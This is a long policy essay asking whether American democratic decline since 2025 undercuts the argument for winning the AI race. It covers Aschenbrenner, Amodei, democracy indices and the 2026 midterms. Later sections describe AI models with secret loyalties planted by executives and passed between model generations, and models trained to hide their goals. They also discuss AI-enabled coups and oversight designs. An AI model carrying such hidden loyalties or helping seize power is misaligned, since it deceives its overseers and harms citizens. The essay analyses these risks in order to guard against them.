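# Does democratic decline in the United States weaken the case for winning the AI race?

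## The 2024 argument that democracies must lead, and what it assumes about the United States

The race argument in AI policy is the claim that democracies, led by the United States, must reach the most powerful AI before autocracies do, especially China. Its supporters fear that an autocracy with such AI could rule without limit. Critics answer that nobody can assume the United States will stay a reliable democracy, so an American lead might create the same danger.

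The best-known versions of the argument appeared in 2024. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2024), made a shorter case in *The Washington Post*. In October, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which proposed a strategy for a coalition of democracies.

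Aschenbrenner writes about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He expects it soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Amodei finds "AGI" imprecise and prefers "powerful AI", his term for AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and able to run as millions of copies. A liberal democracy has free elections, and courts, a legislature and civil liberties that restrain the government between elections. An electoral democracy has free elections but weaker restraints. Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, civil liberties or limits on the executive, usually by an elected government.

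### Aschenbrenner's premises

Aschenbrenner's prose is urgent and full of military history, but the reasoning is orderly enough to number.

1. Superintelligence gives its holder a decisive military advantage. Billions of automated scientists and engineers could pack a century of military invention into less than a decade. Aschenbrenner's comparison is the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a hundred-hour ground war and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as lopsided, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its missiles and submarines first.
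2. A dictator with superintelligence could entrench his rule. Entrenchment is rule by a person or small group that no vote, court, revolt or coup can remove any longer. Robot soldiers and police would obey perfectly, and loyal AI systems could check every citizen for dissent. No past dictatorship was permanent, but this one might be.
3. China can compete. Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models in mid-2024 as level with the second tier of US labs at best, but he expected the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs China, to mobilise once it grasped the stakes. Despite export controls, the US limits on selling advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China, the country could make chips that he judged good enough. In ten years it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. And lax security made American algorithms and trained models easy to steal.
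4. A healthy lead buys time for safety. Aschenbrenner foresees an "intelligence explosion", in which AI automates AI research and improves very fast, and he thinks developers may need to stop for six months in the middle of it to make sure they can still control the systems. A country two years ahead can afford that, and a country two months ahead cannot. He has little faith in a treaty, because if a few months' head start decides everything, each side has a strong reason to cheat. He would rather have the United States offer China a deal once an American victory is plain: noninterference and a share of the benefits, in return for rules on safety and proliferation.
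5. Therefore the United States and its allies must win.

The claims about military power and obedient robots apply to other countries as much as to China. Aschenbrenner singles out the United States as the safe winner because of his view of institutions. He writes that he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and he rejects the simpler argument that dictators must lose because "our values are better". People who may be wrong need ways to find out and change course, so he trusts error correction, experimentation and competition.

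This is a more modest basis for the argument than national virtue, and harder to attack. It also makes the argument depend entirely on government institutions. An administration that could ignore the courts or avoid losing an election would have stopped correcting errors, whatever its values. Situational Awareness partly concedes the risk. Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence would let its holder crush dissent, and that it will be "difficult for anyone to resist the terrible temptation" to use it. He then says he hopes Americans can rely on the wisdom of the Framers of the US Constitution.

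### The premise about American restraint

The disputed premise is that a US government with superintelligence will stay restrained. This premise matters more under Aschenbrenner's forecast than it would in a race between companies. In *The Project*, a later chapter of the series, he predicts that the national security state will take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, probably through defence contracts or a joint venture of the leading companies. The executive branch would then control the system itself, whereas today it could at most regulate the firms that own it. He says this is mainly a description of what will happen, but he also argues that the country will need the government to take this role, adding in brackets, "Yes, regardless of the Administration."

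He calls his defence a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who trusted long-tested institutions over new designs. He argues that laws, courts, checks and balances and a common dedication to liberal democracy have restrained the US government for centuries, and that generals refuse illegal orders. The armed forces could already kill almost every civilian in the country or seize power, but have not done so. He considers private control far worse, because a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He also writes that the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test, apparently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within days.

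He also names specific safeguards. Congress would have to approve trillions of dollars in spending, which gives it leverage over the project. In a footnote he notes that Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials this time. Allies would be another check. His model is the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. That precedent is less reassuring than he implies, because Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, after the war.

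In a podcast released on 4 June 2024, Dwarkesh Patel pressed Aschenbrenner on this point. Patel said people want to beat China because they don't want a top-down authoritarian system to win, so it makes little sense to hand the technology to a top-down government. Donald Trump was then the most likely president in 2025. Anyone who would not trust Altman or Amodei with the means to stage a coup had the same reason to worry about a president who had those means.

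Aschenbrenner answered in the interview that "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years" (his essay says "hundreds of years"). Patel thought the record showed less than that, because US institutions had almost broken several times and eighty years without a nuclear war do not prove that the risk of one was ever low. He read history as showing that dictatorship is the default state of mankind and America a great exception. By the end of the conversation he was partly persuaded, and accepted that a government role might make sense if AI went from human level to superintelligence within about a year.

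Aschenbrenner's comparison of the government with a company board is stronger in this exchange than his case for trusting the government on its own. The long record he cites concerns armies and nuclear weapons, and a commenter on the blog post *On Dwarksh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* gives a reason it may not apply to superintelligence. Nobody can bomb or threaten the world into becoming their private utopia, so the owner of a nuclear arsenal gains little from turning it on society. But a superintelligence that obeys its owner would supply both the plan for that utopia and the means to carry it out.

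The emergency that Aschenbrenner describes also weakens his safeguards. Congress and the courts need time to deliberate, but he expects the situation to change every week. He told Patel that safety in that period would depend more on a sane chain of command than on a deliberative regulatory scheme. The generals are also a problem, because perfectly obedient robots would replace the soldiers whose refusal is so important to the Burkean argument. Aschenbrenner proposes programming the AI systems to follow the constitution and to reject unlawful orders, as officers must. He does not explain who would write those instructions or who could change them. To his credit, he lists the design of checks and balances among the open questions in *The Project* and admits that "scarcely any attention" has gone into it.

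### Altman and Amodei

Altman draws the contrast more simply in his article. Losey's *The Future of AI* (2024) quotes him describing a choice between a world in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and an authoritarian one, in which nations or movements "that don't share our values" use it to cement their power. This is close to the appeal that Aschenbrenner disowns. Altman says that authoritarian regimes such as Russia and China, if they took the lead, would keep the scientific and medical benefits to themselves, force foreign companies to share user data, spy on their own citizens and build new cyberweapons. He told Axios that the "small 'd' democratic" world needed to win (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024). A US administration could use the same tools to spy on its own citizens, but Altman's contrast between democratic and authoritarian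 countries leaves out that possibility.

Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI and use it to set terms for the rest of the world. He calls this the entente strategy, a name he takes from a then forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. The coalition would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would then use military superiority as the stick and an offer to share the benefits of AI as the carrot, drawing in more and more countries until its rivals were better off accepting the offer than competing. At best, Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have prevailed.

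Amodei writes that the historical trend towards democracy is loose, with frequent and recent backsliding. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy by nature, since it seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He also separates the contest between countries from the contest between democracy and autocracy within each country, and acknowledges that injustices happen in democracies all the time.

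But his answer to the internal contest depends on the external one. He argues that if democracies control the most powerful AI, they can counter autocratic propaganda and get uncensored information and AI tools to people living under repressive governments, while better health and education raise support for democracy generally. At home, he wants AI to help make courts more impartial, watch for violations of rights and deliver public services. These remedies are for a democracy that falls short of its promises. His discussion of governance does not consider what happens if the leading member of the coalition turns its AI against its own constitution, when it would already have military superiority and control over chips.

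### The first objections

The most prominent early attack on the entente strategy, *The Hopium Wars* by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2024), was not about American politics. Tegmark argued that the strategy fails whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He calls the competition a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, because he believes whoever builds AGI first will release a system that nobody can control, and the US government will fall along with every other human authority. He proposes that each country, out of self-interest, ban uncontrollable AGI and keep developing "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals.

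Tegmark's objection would hold even if the United States were a flawless democracy, because it concerns engineers failing to control the AI. Doubts about American democracy matter when the engineers succeed and the AI does what its owner wants. Progress on control therefore weakens Tegmark's objection and strengthens the one based on those doubts.

One of the commenters under *The Hopium Wars*, on the forum LessWrong, set out part of this relation as a formula. Write E for permanent authoritarian rule and C for the case in which humans keep control of AI. People can only rule through AI that they control, so

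P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C)

The commenter suggested that both camps might agree that P(E | C) is high and differ only about P(C). The dispute over American democracy, however, is about P(E | C). If either the United States or China gets there first, P(E | C) is the average of the risk under each country, weighted by its chance of winning. Racing raises the United States' chance, and the benefit is the size of that increase multiplied by the gap between the two risks.

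Suppose, for illustration, that racing raises the American chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and that the risk of permanent authoritarian rule is 90% if China wins. If the risk is 10% when the United States wins, racing cuts the overall risk by 16 points. If it is 60%, racing cuts the overall risk by only 6. American democratic decline therefore shrinks the benefit of racing but doesn't reverse it, as long as the risk remains higher if China wins. The smaller benefit then has to outweigh the race's effect on P(C), which Tegmark considers large.

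Talk of national survival could itself raise the American risk. Political scientists call it securitisation when leaders present an issue as a threat to survival and the public comes to accept measures it would normally refuse, such as mass surveillance or detention without trial. Aschenbrenner expects the coming mobilisation to resemble March 2020, when the country shut down within weeks and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP to fight Covid. An emergency like that gives a government the most room to escape the restraints he relies on.

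Other commenters under Tegmark's essay argued about whether America or China would use such power better. One, who lived in neither country, asked whether any supporter of the race had ever made the case that the Americans were the good guys, and thought the United States the more violent and reckless of the two. A second commenter granted some of that but argued that US institutions didn't have to be sound, only much better than those of the Chinese party-state, and that the United States, unlike China, was a functioning democracy. The commenter thought a government that answers to voters would have reason to share the gains widely, because self-replicating factories could enrich the whole world and win allies at almost no cost.

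A third participant saw no good reason to believe that American democracy made the United States the better choice for the rest of the world, and thought foreign policy was a more relevant comparison. They said people far from both countries were more likely to be bombed by the United States than by China. This is a fair objection to the claim that an American lead is better for everyone. But China's restraint abroad may reflect weakness more than principle, as someone else in the thread observed, and superintelligence would remove that weakness.

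The commenter who gave the comparative reply had already qualified it, writing that it seemed "pretty questionable whether the US will remain a true democracy" and that the November 2024 election would give some insight into how resilient US democracy was.

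## The evidence of democratic decline in the United States since 2025

Political scientists have sharply lowered their ratings of American democracy since that commenter wrote, though they still rate the country far above China. Most of the numbers in the debate come from three organizations. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Freedom House is a research and advocacy group in Washington. Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who survey their colleagues and the public about the United States.

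### How the measures work

V-Dem asks specialists on each country to score hundreds of narrow indicators, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media. Usually five or more specialists rate each indicator independently. V-Dem uses the scores to calculate a Liberal Democracy Index from 0 to 1, which covers the quality of elections, freedom of speech and association, limits on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties. It also classifies each country as a closed autocracy, electoral autocracy, electoral democracy or liberal democracy.

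Freedom House gives each country up to four points on each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, for a maximum of 100. It tries to rate the freedom people have in practice. Bright Line Watch asks its respondents to rate American democracy from 0 to 100.

| Measure | US before 2025 | US, latest | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0–1) | 0.75 (2024) | 0.57 (2025) | about 0.04 in earlier editions |
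| Freedom House (0–100) | 84 (2024) | 81 (2025) | 9 (2025) |
| Bright Line Watch experts (0–100) | 67 (November 2024) | 60 (July 2026) | – |

The United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, according to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). V-Dem now classes it as an electoral democracy (Verfassungsblog, *Losing Liberal Democracy*, 2026). The V-Dem report places China among the lowest-scoring countries in the world.

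The United States' fall on V-Dem's index in 2025 was about three times the next largest in the world that year. Of 25,464 yearly country scores going back to 1789, only 36 show a bigger one-year drop, the biggest being the Netherlands' in 1940. V-Dem's steering committee puts the plausible range for the United States' 2025 score at 0.51 to 0.62.

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) shows a much smaller change. The United States lost three points in 2025, after losing nine between 2005 and 2024. The results differ from V-Dem's partly because the two organizations calculate their scores differently. Freedom House scores in whole points, and most of its questions concern things that hardly changed in 2025, such as religious freedom. V-Dem gives more weight to limits on the executive, where most of the change occurred.

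### What fell and what held

V-Dem's score for the limits that Congress places on the president fell 29%, from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in over a century. The V-Dem Institute's report rounds the fall up to one-third. The score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The specialists' rating of whether Congress would in practice investigate illegal or unethical conduct by the executive fell from 3.7 out of 4 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. Ratings of civil liberties and media freedom also fell.

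The right to vote, freedom of association and the running of elections changed little or not at all. But V-Dem's specialists rate elections only in years when they are held, so the 2025 index still uses their ratings of the 2024 election.

Freedom House took one point off each of three questions. It cited paralysis in Congress alongside the president's growing claims of authority to act alone, weaker safeguards against corruption, and reprisals for political speech. It still gave full marks for national elections and for the opposition's chance of winning power.

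Most of the damage is therefore to the restraints that operate between elections. Those are the long-tested institutions that Aschenbrenner appealed to, and they would have to be the main check on a government that acquired superintelligence midway through a presidential term.

### Three events behind the scores

Aschenbrenner expected Congress to have leverage over an AI project because it controls government spending. In August 2025 the administration cancelled billions of dollars in foreign aid that Congress had approved. It used a "pocket rescission", a request to cancel funds that arrives so late in the financial year that the money expires before Congress acts. No president had used one for some 50 years. The administration called the spending wasteful and said that budget law allowed the cancellation, while opponents called it illegal. Freedom House notes that the Supreme Court let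 it go ahead without ruling on whether it was legal.

The second event was President Trump's use of the National Guard in American cities. In 2025 he sent troops to Los Angeles without the consent of California's governor, after clashes between protesters and immigration agents, and he prepared to do the same in Chicago and Portland. The administration said it had to protect federal officers and property, and that a separate deployment in Washington, DC, was meant to fight crime. In late December, after several defeats in court, Trump ended his effort to deploy troops in Chicago and Portland.

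The government also revoked hundreds of visas during the year, some over nonviolent remarks about subjects such as the war in Gaza. It said it was acting against hostility to the United States and support for terrorist organisations. A federal court ruled in September that the government had unfairly targeted noncitizens for their speech, and the government said it would appeal.

Judges ruled against the president in two of these disputes, and he backed down in the military one. This fits V-Dem's finding that the courts have weakened much less than Congress. But courts are slow, and the administration has often persuaded the Supreme Court to leave its measures in place while cases continue.

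### The November 2026 midterms

Staffan Lindberg, who edits V-Dem's annual report, called the midterms "a critical test" because a fall in the election ratings would lower the US score further (V-Dem Institute, 2026). At Trump's request, officials in Texas, Missouri and North Carolina had redrawn their congressional districts to win about seven more Republican seats, and California's Democrats had responded with a map to win about five more for their party. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) rated elections "under pressure" from July to mid-October. The 31 election experts surveyed by the news site Votebeat thought federal agents might disrupt voting but doubted that anyone would overturn a result (Rakich, 2026, *31 election experts weigh in on whether Trump will interfere*).

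Republicans lost control of Congress in the 2026 midterms. *Democrats won big in the midterms* (Parks, 2026) reported the next day that Trump, who had alleged widespread fraud for ten years, seemed to accept the defeat. He said he was "absolutely willing" to do so. Days later he was sharing posts that questioned the Democrats' totals, including one that called the vote in the Texas governor's race "Looney Tunes numbers". *Trump Shares Posts Questioning Midterm Election Results* (Mollman, 2026) found no post at that stage in which he called the results fraudulent or withdrew his acceptance.

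Most Republicans did not join the president in questioning the outcome, wrote Klawans (2026) in *The midterm rout could be the end of GOP election fraud claims*. One Republican county official in Arizona told the party that election denial had to stop, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026). A month after the vote, Crosscheck, a small fact-checking site, reviewed the president's allegations in *Trump’s 2026 Midterm Fraud Claims Are Contradicted by Courts and Auditors* (2026). It reported that courts and auditors had found no irregularities and that every certified audit had confirmed the count.

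This is good evidence that American elections still work, because a party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress, and had redrawn districts in its own favour, still lost. The result may also reverse some of the decline V-Dem recorded in 2025, since much of it came from a friendly Congress choosing not to use powers it still has. But Trump's own office was not at stake. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and his response to its subpoenas and spending decisions will be a better test of executive restraint than the vote was.

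### Do the experts exaggerate?

All these ratings depend on judgement, and raters' standards can change over time. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared expert ratings around the world with countable measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits and how many journalists governments jail. The expert ratings showed a global decline over the previous decade, but the countable measures showed little. One possible explanation was that experts had started to rate more harshly because they kept reading about a crisis of democracy. Little and Meng did not deny that particular countries had become less democratic.

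V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen replied that the countable indicators leave out much of what democracy involves, and that they found little sign that their coders had grown more pessimistic. The political scientist Michael Miller argued that such indicators work badly in countries that are still democracies, because a leader can do a lot of damage before his party stops losing elections.

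The United States illustrates Miller's point. It easily passes Little and Meng's best-known test, because the president's party lost in 2020, 2024 and 2026. But other countable measures point toward decline. Trump issued more than 220 executive orders in 2025, more than in his whole first term, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. The House held 362 votes, its second-lowest total since 2001. These figures don't depend on a coder's judgment, though they don't show whether any particular order was lawful.

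Conservatives object more bluntly that Bright Line Watch is biased. Liberty Nation's *Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing* cites a media-ratings site that places the group left of centre. Academics may well lean left, and Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) acknowledges that its experts have tended to predict more trouble than occurs. But in the same survey, the public rated American democracy at 52, below the experts' 60, and Republicans rated it at 59. The experts' rating has also risen from a low of 53 in April 2025, which suggests that they are not simply becoming more pessimistic.

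Pew Research Center (2026) compared three indices and found that all of them declined notably in 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because experts who share a bias could introduce it into each index. The decline itself is still hard to dispute, but the size of V-Dem's drop is less certain. The claim that this drop is unprecedented in American history depends on comparing today's ratings with judgements about the distant past.

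### The case for presidential control

Defenders of the administration don't regard the concentration of power as a decline. They argue that the Constitution gives executive power to one elected person, so an official the president cannot dismiss is not accountable to anyone the voters chose. Trump made this argument in a February 2025 order that brought independent agencies under closer White House supervision. The Supreme Court has since removed those agencies' leaders' protections against dismissal in *Trump v. Slaughter*, one of several recent rulings that at least three-quarters of Bright Line Watch's experts consider a threat to democracy.

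The argument has some force against the indices, which tend to count an official's independence from the president as a democratic good. Voters have a grievance if they elect a president and the bureaucracy carries on as before. But presidential control makes officials answerable to voters only if voters can find out what officials are doing. In January 2025 Trump removed 18 inspectors general, whose job is to uncover abuse inside government, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. The argument also doesn't justify overriding Congress on spending, since voters elect Congress too.

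An executive branch that obeys one person completely may be more accountable at the next election, but this does little to strengthen the case for winning the AI race, because until then the branch's restraint depends on that person.

### How often countries recover

Democratic decline is often reversible. In *When Autocratization is Reversed* (2025), Marina Nord and colleagues found that about half of the declines since 1900 were eventually reversed, as were almost three-quarters of those in the last 30 years. Most of the countries that recovered returned to their earlier level of democracy or exceeded it. But *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), by Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, argues that most such recoveries do not last.

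The V-Dem Institute counts only ten countries in recovery at the end of 2025, against 44 in decline. Five of the ten, including Brazil and Poland, reversed their decline before their democracies broke down. Elections removed the national leadership in Brazil and Poland, which the American midterms could not do. Poland was still below its 2015 level two years after its change of government. The United States did not fully recover from Trump's first term either. Its score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during those four years and had risen only to 0.79 by 2023.

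Much depends on the 2028 presidential election. Bright Line Watch's experts expect American democracy to be rated 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins and 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins. If Trump's chosen candidate wins, they expect 49, lower than any rating since the surveys began in 2017.

### What the scores imply about a government with far stronger AI

The same survey contains the closest thing to an estimate of entrenchment in the United States. The experts gave an average probability of 8% that by 2032 the country will have a system in which those in power face no real checks and voters cannot remove them. That is close to the lower of the two American risks in the earlier illustration, at which racing still brought a large benefit. However, the experts were forecasting ordinary politics and were not asked to assume that the president had superintelligence.

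V-Dem and Freedom House likewise rate what governments did with the powers they had. A score of 0.57 reflects how much restraint remained while a president still depended on people who could refuse orders, so it does not measure how much would remain if machines did the work instead. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is more direct evidence on that question than any index.

Freedom House still rates the United States as far freer than China. It gives the United States 32 out of 40 for political rights and 49 out of 60 for civil liberties, and gives China −2 and 11. (A score can fall below zero because Freedom House deducts points from governments that deliberately change a territory's ethnic make-up.) The CCP already rules without competitive elections or independent courts, while an American leader would have to break elections and courts that still function to gain similar power.

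The speed of the American decline is a bigger problem for the race argument than the current level of democracy. V-Dem's index for the United States fell by almost a quarter in one year, and recoveries usually have to wait for an election. Aschenbrenner expects AI to go from human level to superintelligence in about a year. If he is right, the country's long democratic record would matter less than who was in office that year and whether Congress was willing to stop them.

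## How AI could turn an American lead against Americans

In 2025 several writers argued that advanced AI could let a president carry out his orders without relying on other people. If they are right, even a country with excellent democracy scores could quickly lose its democracy, and the recent American decline matters mainly because it makes an attempt to seize power more likely.

The most detailed version is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy. The three authors consider AI that outperforms the top human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. No such systems existed when they wrote. They think one person could use them to take over an established democracy, and that a coup in the country with the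 most advanced AI might give the coup's leaders control over the rest of the world too. A large American lead would protect against China, but it would also increase what someone could gain from a coup in Washington.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A general planning a coup has to recruit people, any of whom may refuse or report him. With obedient robots, he wouldn't have to recruit anyone. He also wouldn't need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

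Forethought expects strong pressure for armies to buy AI systems that follow the law rather than blindly loyal ones. It sees the danger in compromises that look reasonable at the time, and the leaders who demand them need not be planning a coup. In one scenario, a military hurries to deploy robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that the robots obey him, so the developers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which comes first. In another, a popular president replaces civil servants with AI that puts presidential directives first and makes only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow it.

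The second scenario could happen without robot soldiers, and it is closer to what happened in the United States in 2025. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI labour, a president could watch far more people and enforce the law selectively against opponents. AI systems loyal to the president could also take over work in bodies that are supposed to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. And a government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, a problem already familiar in countries that depend on revenue from natural resources.

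These arguments are about future systems, and the authors give no probability for a coup. DOGE, the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, saved little money and produced few successful examples of automation, according to Schneier on Security's *AI in Government*. Many on the American left had feared it would hand the government over to machines. DOGE's poor results are somewhat reassuring about the tools it had, but they are weak evidence about systems that outperform experts.

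### Hidden loyalties and exclusive access

An army that requires its AI systems to follow the law could still receive systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve their institution while working for someone else. Researchers have already trained models to hide their goals until they get a chance to act on them. In early 2025, such deception was crude, and it would have been hard for anyone to slip it into a major model without colleagues noticing.

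Forethought argues that this protection would disappear once AI does the research. A chief executive could order obedient AI systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty to its successors, until one of them designed or ran military systems. The loyalty might be several generations old by the time the army tested the systems it was buying. Detection methods may improve, but auditors could still miss the loyalty if they have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or if the company withholds its training data.

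A third danger, which exists even if the army doesn't use AI, is that a few executives or officials could have sole access to a huge AI workforce. The paper estimates that by 2030 a single project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if AI by then uses computing power as efficiently as the brain. Because the copies never rest, they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Whoever controlled them could use them to design and build drones in secret, break into other people's automated weapons, or provide superior political and legal advice on dismantling checks on their power.

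Rising costs could leave only a few companies able to compete, and the first to automate its research might pull far ahead of the rest. That company's executives could demand unrestricted models for productivity, and a U.S. president could demand them for national security.

A government could also merge the leading companies into one project, roughly as Aschenbrenner predicts. The authors advise against this unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They accept that a single project could slow the race and protect models from theft. But it would leave no rival lab able to check its systems, and the military would depend on one supplier.

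### Teaching machines to disobey

Aschenbrenner relies on officers to refuse illegal orders. He also predicts robots that would replace those officers, so he wants developers to train the robots to refuse illegal orders too. Forethought also wants this, but its analysis shows that he leaves much unsolved.

Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for staying within the law. An AI that refuses illegal orders would have to judge for itself which orders are illegal, perhaps while the president insists that they are legal and uses AI to write the justification. If developers train it to follow the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people gain enormous power, because they may have intentions that no one else can find in the text. If it always defers to a supreme court, the court gains an army that would enforce even an absurd ruling, such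 as one declaring the judges to be the government, which human soldiers would probably ignore. If it interprets the rules alone, somebody may find a loophole. One proposal is to test models on a huge number of difficult cases, including absurd ones.

Human soldiers face the same ambiguities, but each decides separately, so a plotter cannot be sure how many will follow him. A million copies of one AI model would probably all make the same mistake.

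For that reason, many of the paper's other safeguards divide control. No individual should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, so large operations would need approval from several officers, and perhaps a court could veto them. The military should buy from several suppliers that use different companies' AI, because systems built on one company's models could all share the same hidden loyalty. Auditors should have access to training data and code, and security rules should bind chief executives as well as junior staff. Legislators from all major parties should know what the strongest models can do. More tentatively, the authors suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on citizens at home, which would leave human troops to respond to any domestic uprising.

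They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. Their best answer is that many people who seize power are opportunists, so a safeguard can work by denying them an easy chance. They also point out that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, but this answer is weaker because a government can pressure a supplier in many ways. A Hoover Institution podcast examines an early test, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over "all lawful use" of its model.

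Restraining the government is not enough either, because the state could lose its authority to private groups with powerful AI. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) calls such a state the "absent Leviathan", the opposite of the "despotic Leviathan", which has overwhelming powers of surveillance. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading control across more companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026). That would reduce the power anyone could seize in a single coup, but the United States would have to give up the commanding lead that advocates of winning the race want.

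### Competing with China while expecting a tyrant

Some writers accept the danger at home and still want to stay ahead of China. The programmer Jordan Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, lists about thirty "implicit guardrails", which are limits on power that exist only because humans do the work. For example, employees can quit or talk to reporters, and able people often refuse to serve tyrants, who end up with mediocre followers. The police also cannot enforce every law against everyone. The slow pace of change is another guardrail. If AI made society change ten times faster, a president would hold office through forty years' worth of change in a single term.

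Fisher also argues that competition makes the problem worse, because a dictatorship could divert all its citizens' electricity and chips to weapons research, while a free country divides its computing power among millions of private uses. To keep up, the free country would have to concentrate its computing power, and a single leader could then take control of it. He therefore thinks that a country that only slows AI down will lose to China, and that one that only automates its army and executive may never be free again. He assumes that "one day we'll elect a would-be tyrant", so he wants the United States to rebuild its checks and balances while staying dominant.

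Under his plan, Congress would have AI as strong as the executive's and as much computing power. Its systems would read every instruction officials give to government AI and every response, and pass anything suspicious to a small committee. Congress could quickly stop paying for the executive's computing. Government AI would have to follow the Constitution as the courts interpret it. Auditing should start while people still build the models, so that trustworthy early systems can check later ones, and competing companies' systems should check each other.

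Fisher illustrates this with a comic story set in 2030. A president orders the FBI's AI to build a case against his political opponents, and it refuses. He has a foreign ally fabricate evidence against one of them, but Congress's AI detects the fabrication. He then tries to bring in a more obedient model, but a million citizens pool their computing power and find the flaw hidden in the model.

The plan would make misconduct easier to find, but recent American experience suggests that finding it is only part of the problem. Much of the decline that V-Dem recorded came from Congress choosing not to use its powers, and an AI inspector cannot make senators act. The new Congress may be more willing to act, but a president can veto these laws, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. It would therefore be much safer to pass them under a president who accepts oversight.

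Harris and Harris (2025), of the firm Gladstone AI, reached a similar position from a national security perspective. *America's Superintelligence Project* draws on their interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and AI researchers. They want the United States to build a substantial lead and delay China's progress, partly through sabotage. Yet they also write that American checks and balances "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence", and that a political appointee who ran a national superintelligence project for four years might have more power than any leader in history.

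Their model for oversight is the nuclear chain of command, which has to balance security, speed and democratic accountability. They write that base commanders have authority to launch in some circumstances, subject to extra checks, and they would likewise let a project's staff make some urgent decisions within narrow limits. They leave open how many people should have to approve major decisions. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because a nuclear weapon's operator chooses little more than where to aim and whether to launch, while an AI system's operator can give it almost any written instruction. Somebody would therefore have to check the instructions too. If a model is very persuasive, no member of the team should be able to consult it alone.

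Harris and Harris acknowledge that oversight takes time and that every additional overseer is another person who might leak secrets to China. They still think credible oversight would help the United States compete, because other countries would have to choose sides and would be more willing to trust a project that answers to voters.

### The comparative reply

A defender of the race argument can accept every danger described so far and still prefer an American lead. This comparative reply requires only that American institutions be much better than China's. An American president faces independent judges, fifty state governments, a press that publishes leaks and several rival AI companies. State and local officials run the elections, and in November 2026 voters took control of Congress from the president's party. To entrench himself, a president would have to overcome all of these checks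 within a few years, while millions of people could still see what he was doing and resist.

Xi Jinping has far fewer obstacles to remove. Harris and Harris argue that a superintelligence under the CCP would in practice belong to Xi personally, with no chance of real public oversight. They think even Chinese officials might suffer, since Xi would no longer need them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democracies can combine innovation with independent oversight and "the ability to course-correct through representative government".

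Courts have no troops and rely on officials to obey their rulings. In an automated agency, a ruling would take effect only if the developers had made the system put court orders above the president's. Reporters rely on insiders for information, and a fully automated agency would have no employees to talk to them. Courts and the press would therefore need deliberate replacements for the compliance and information that people in government now provide without anyone planning it.

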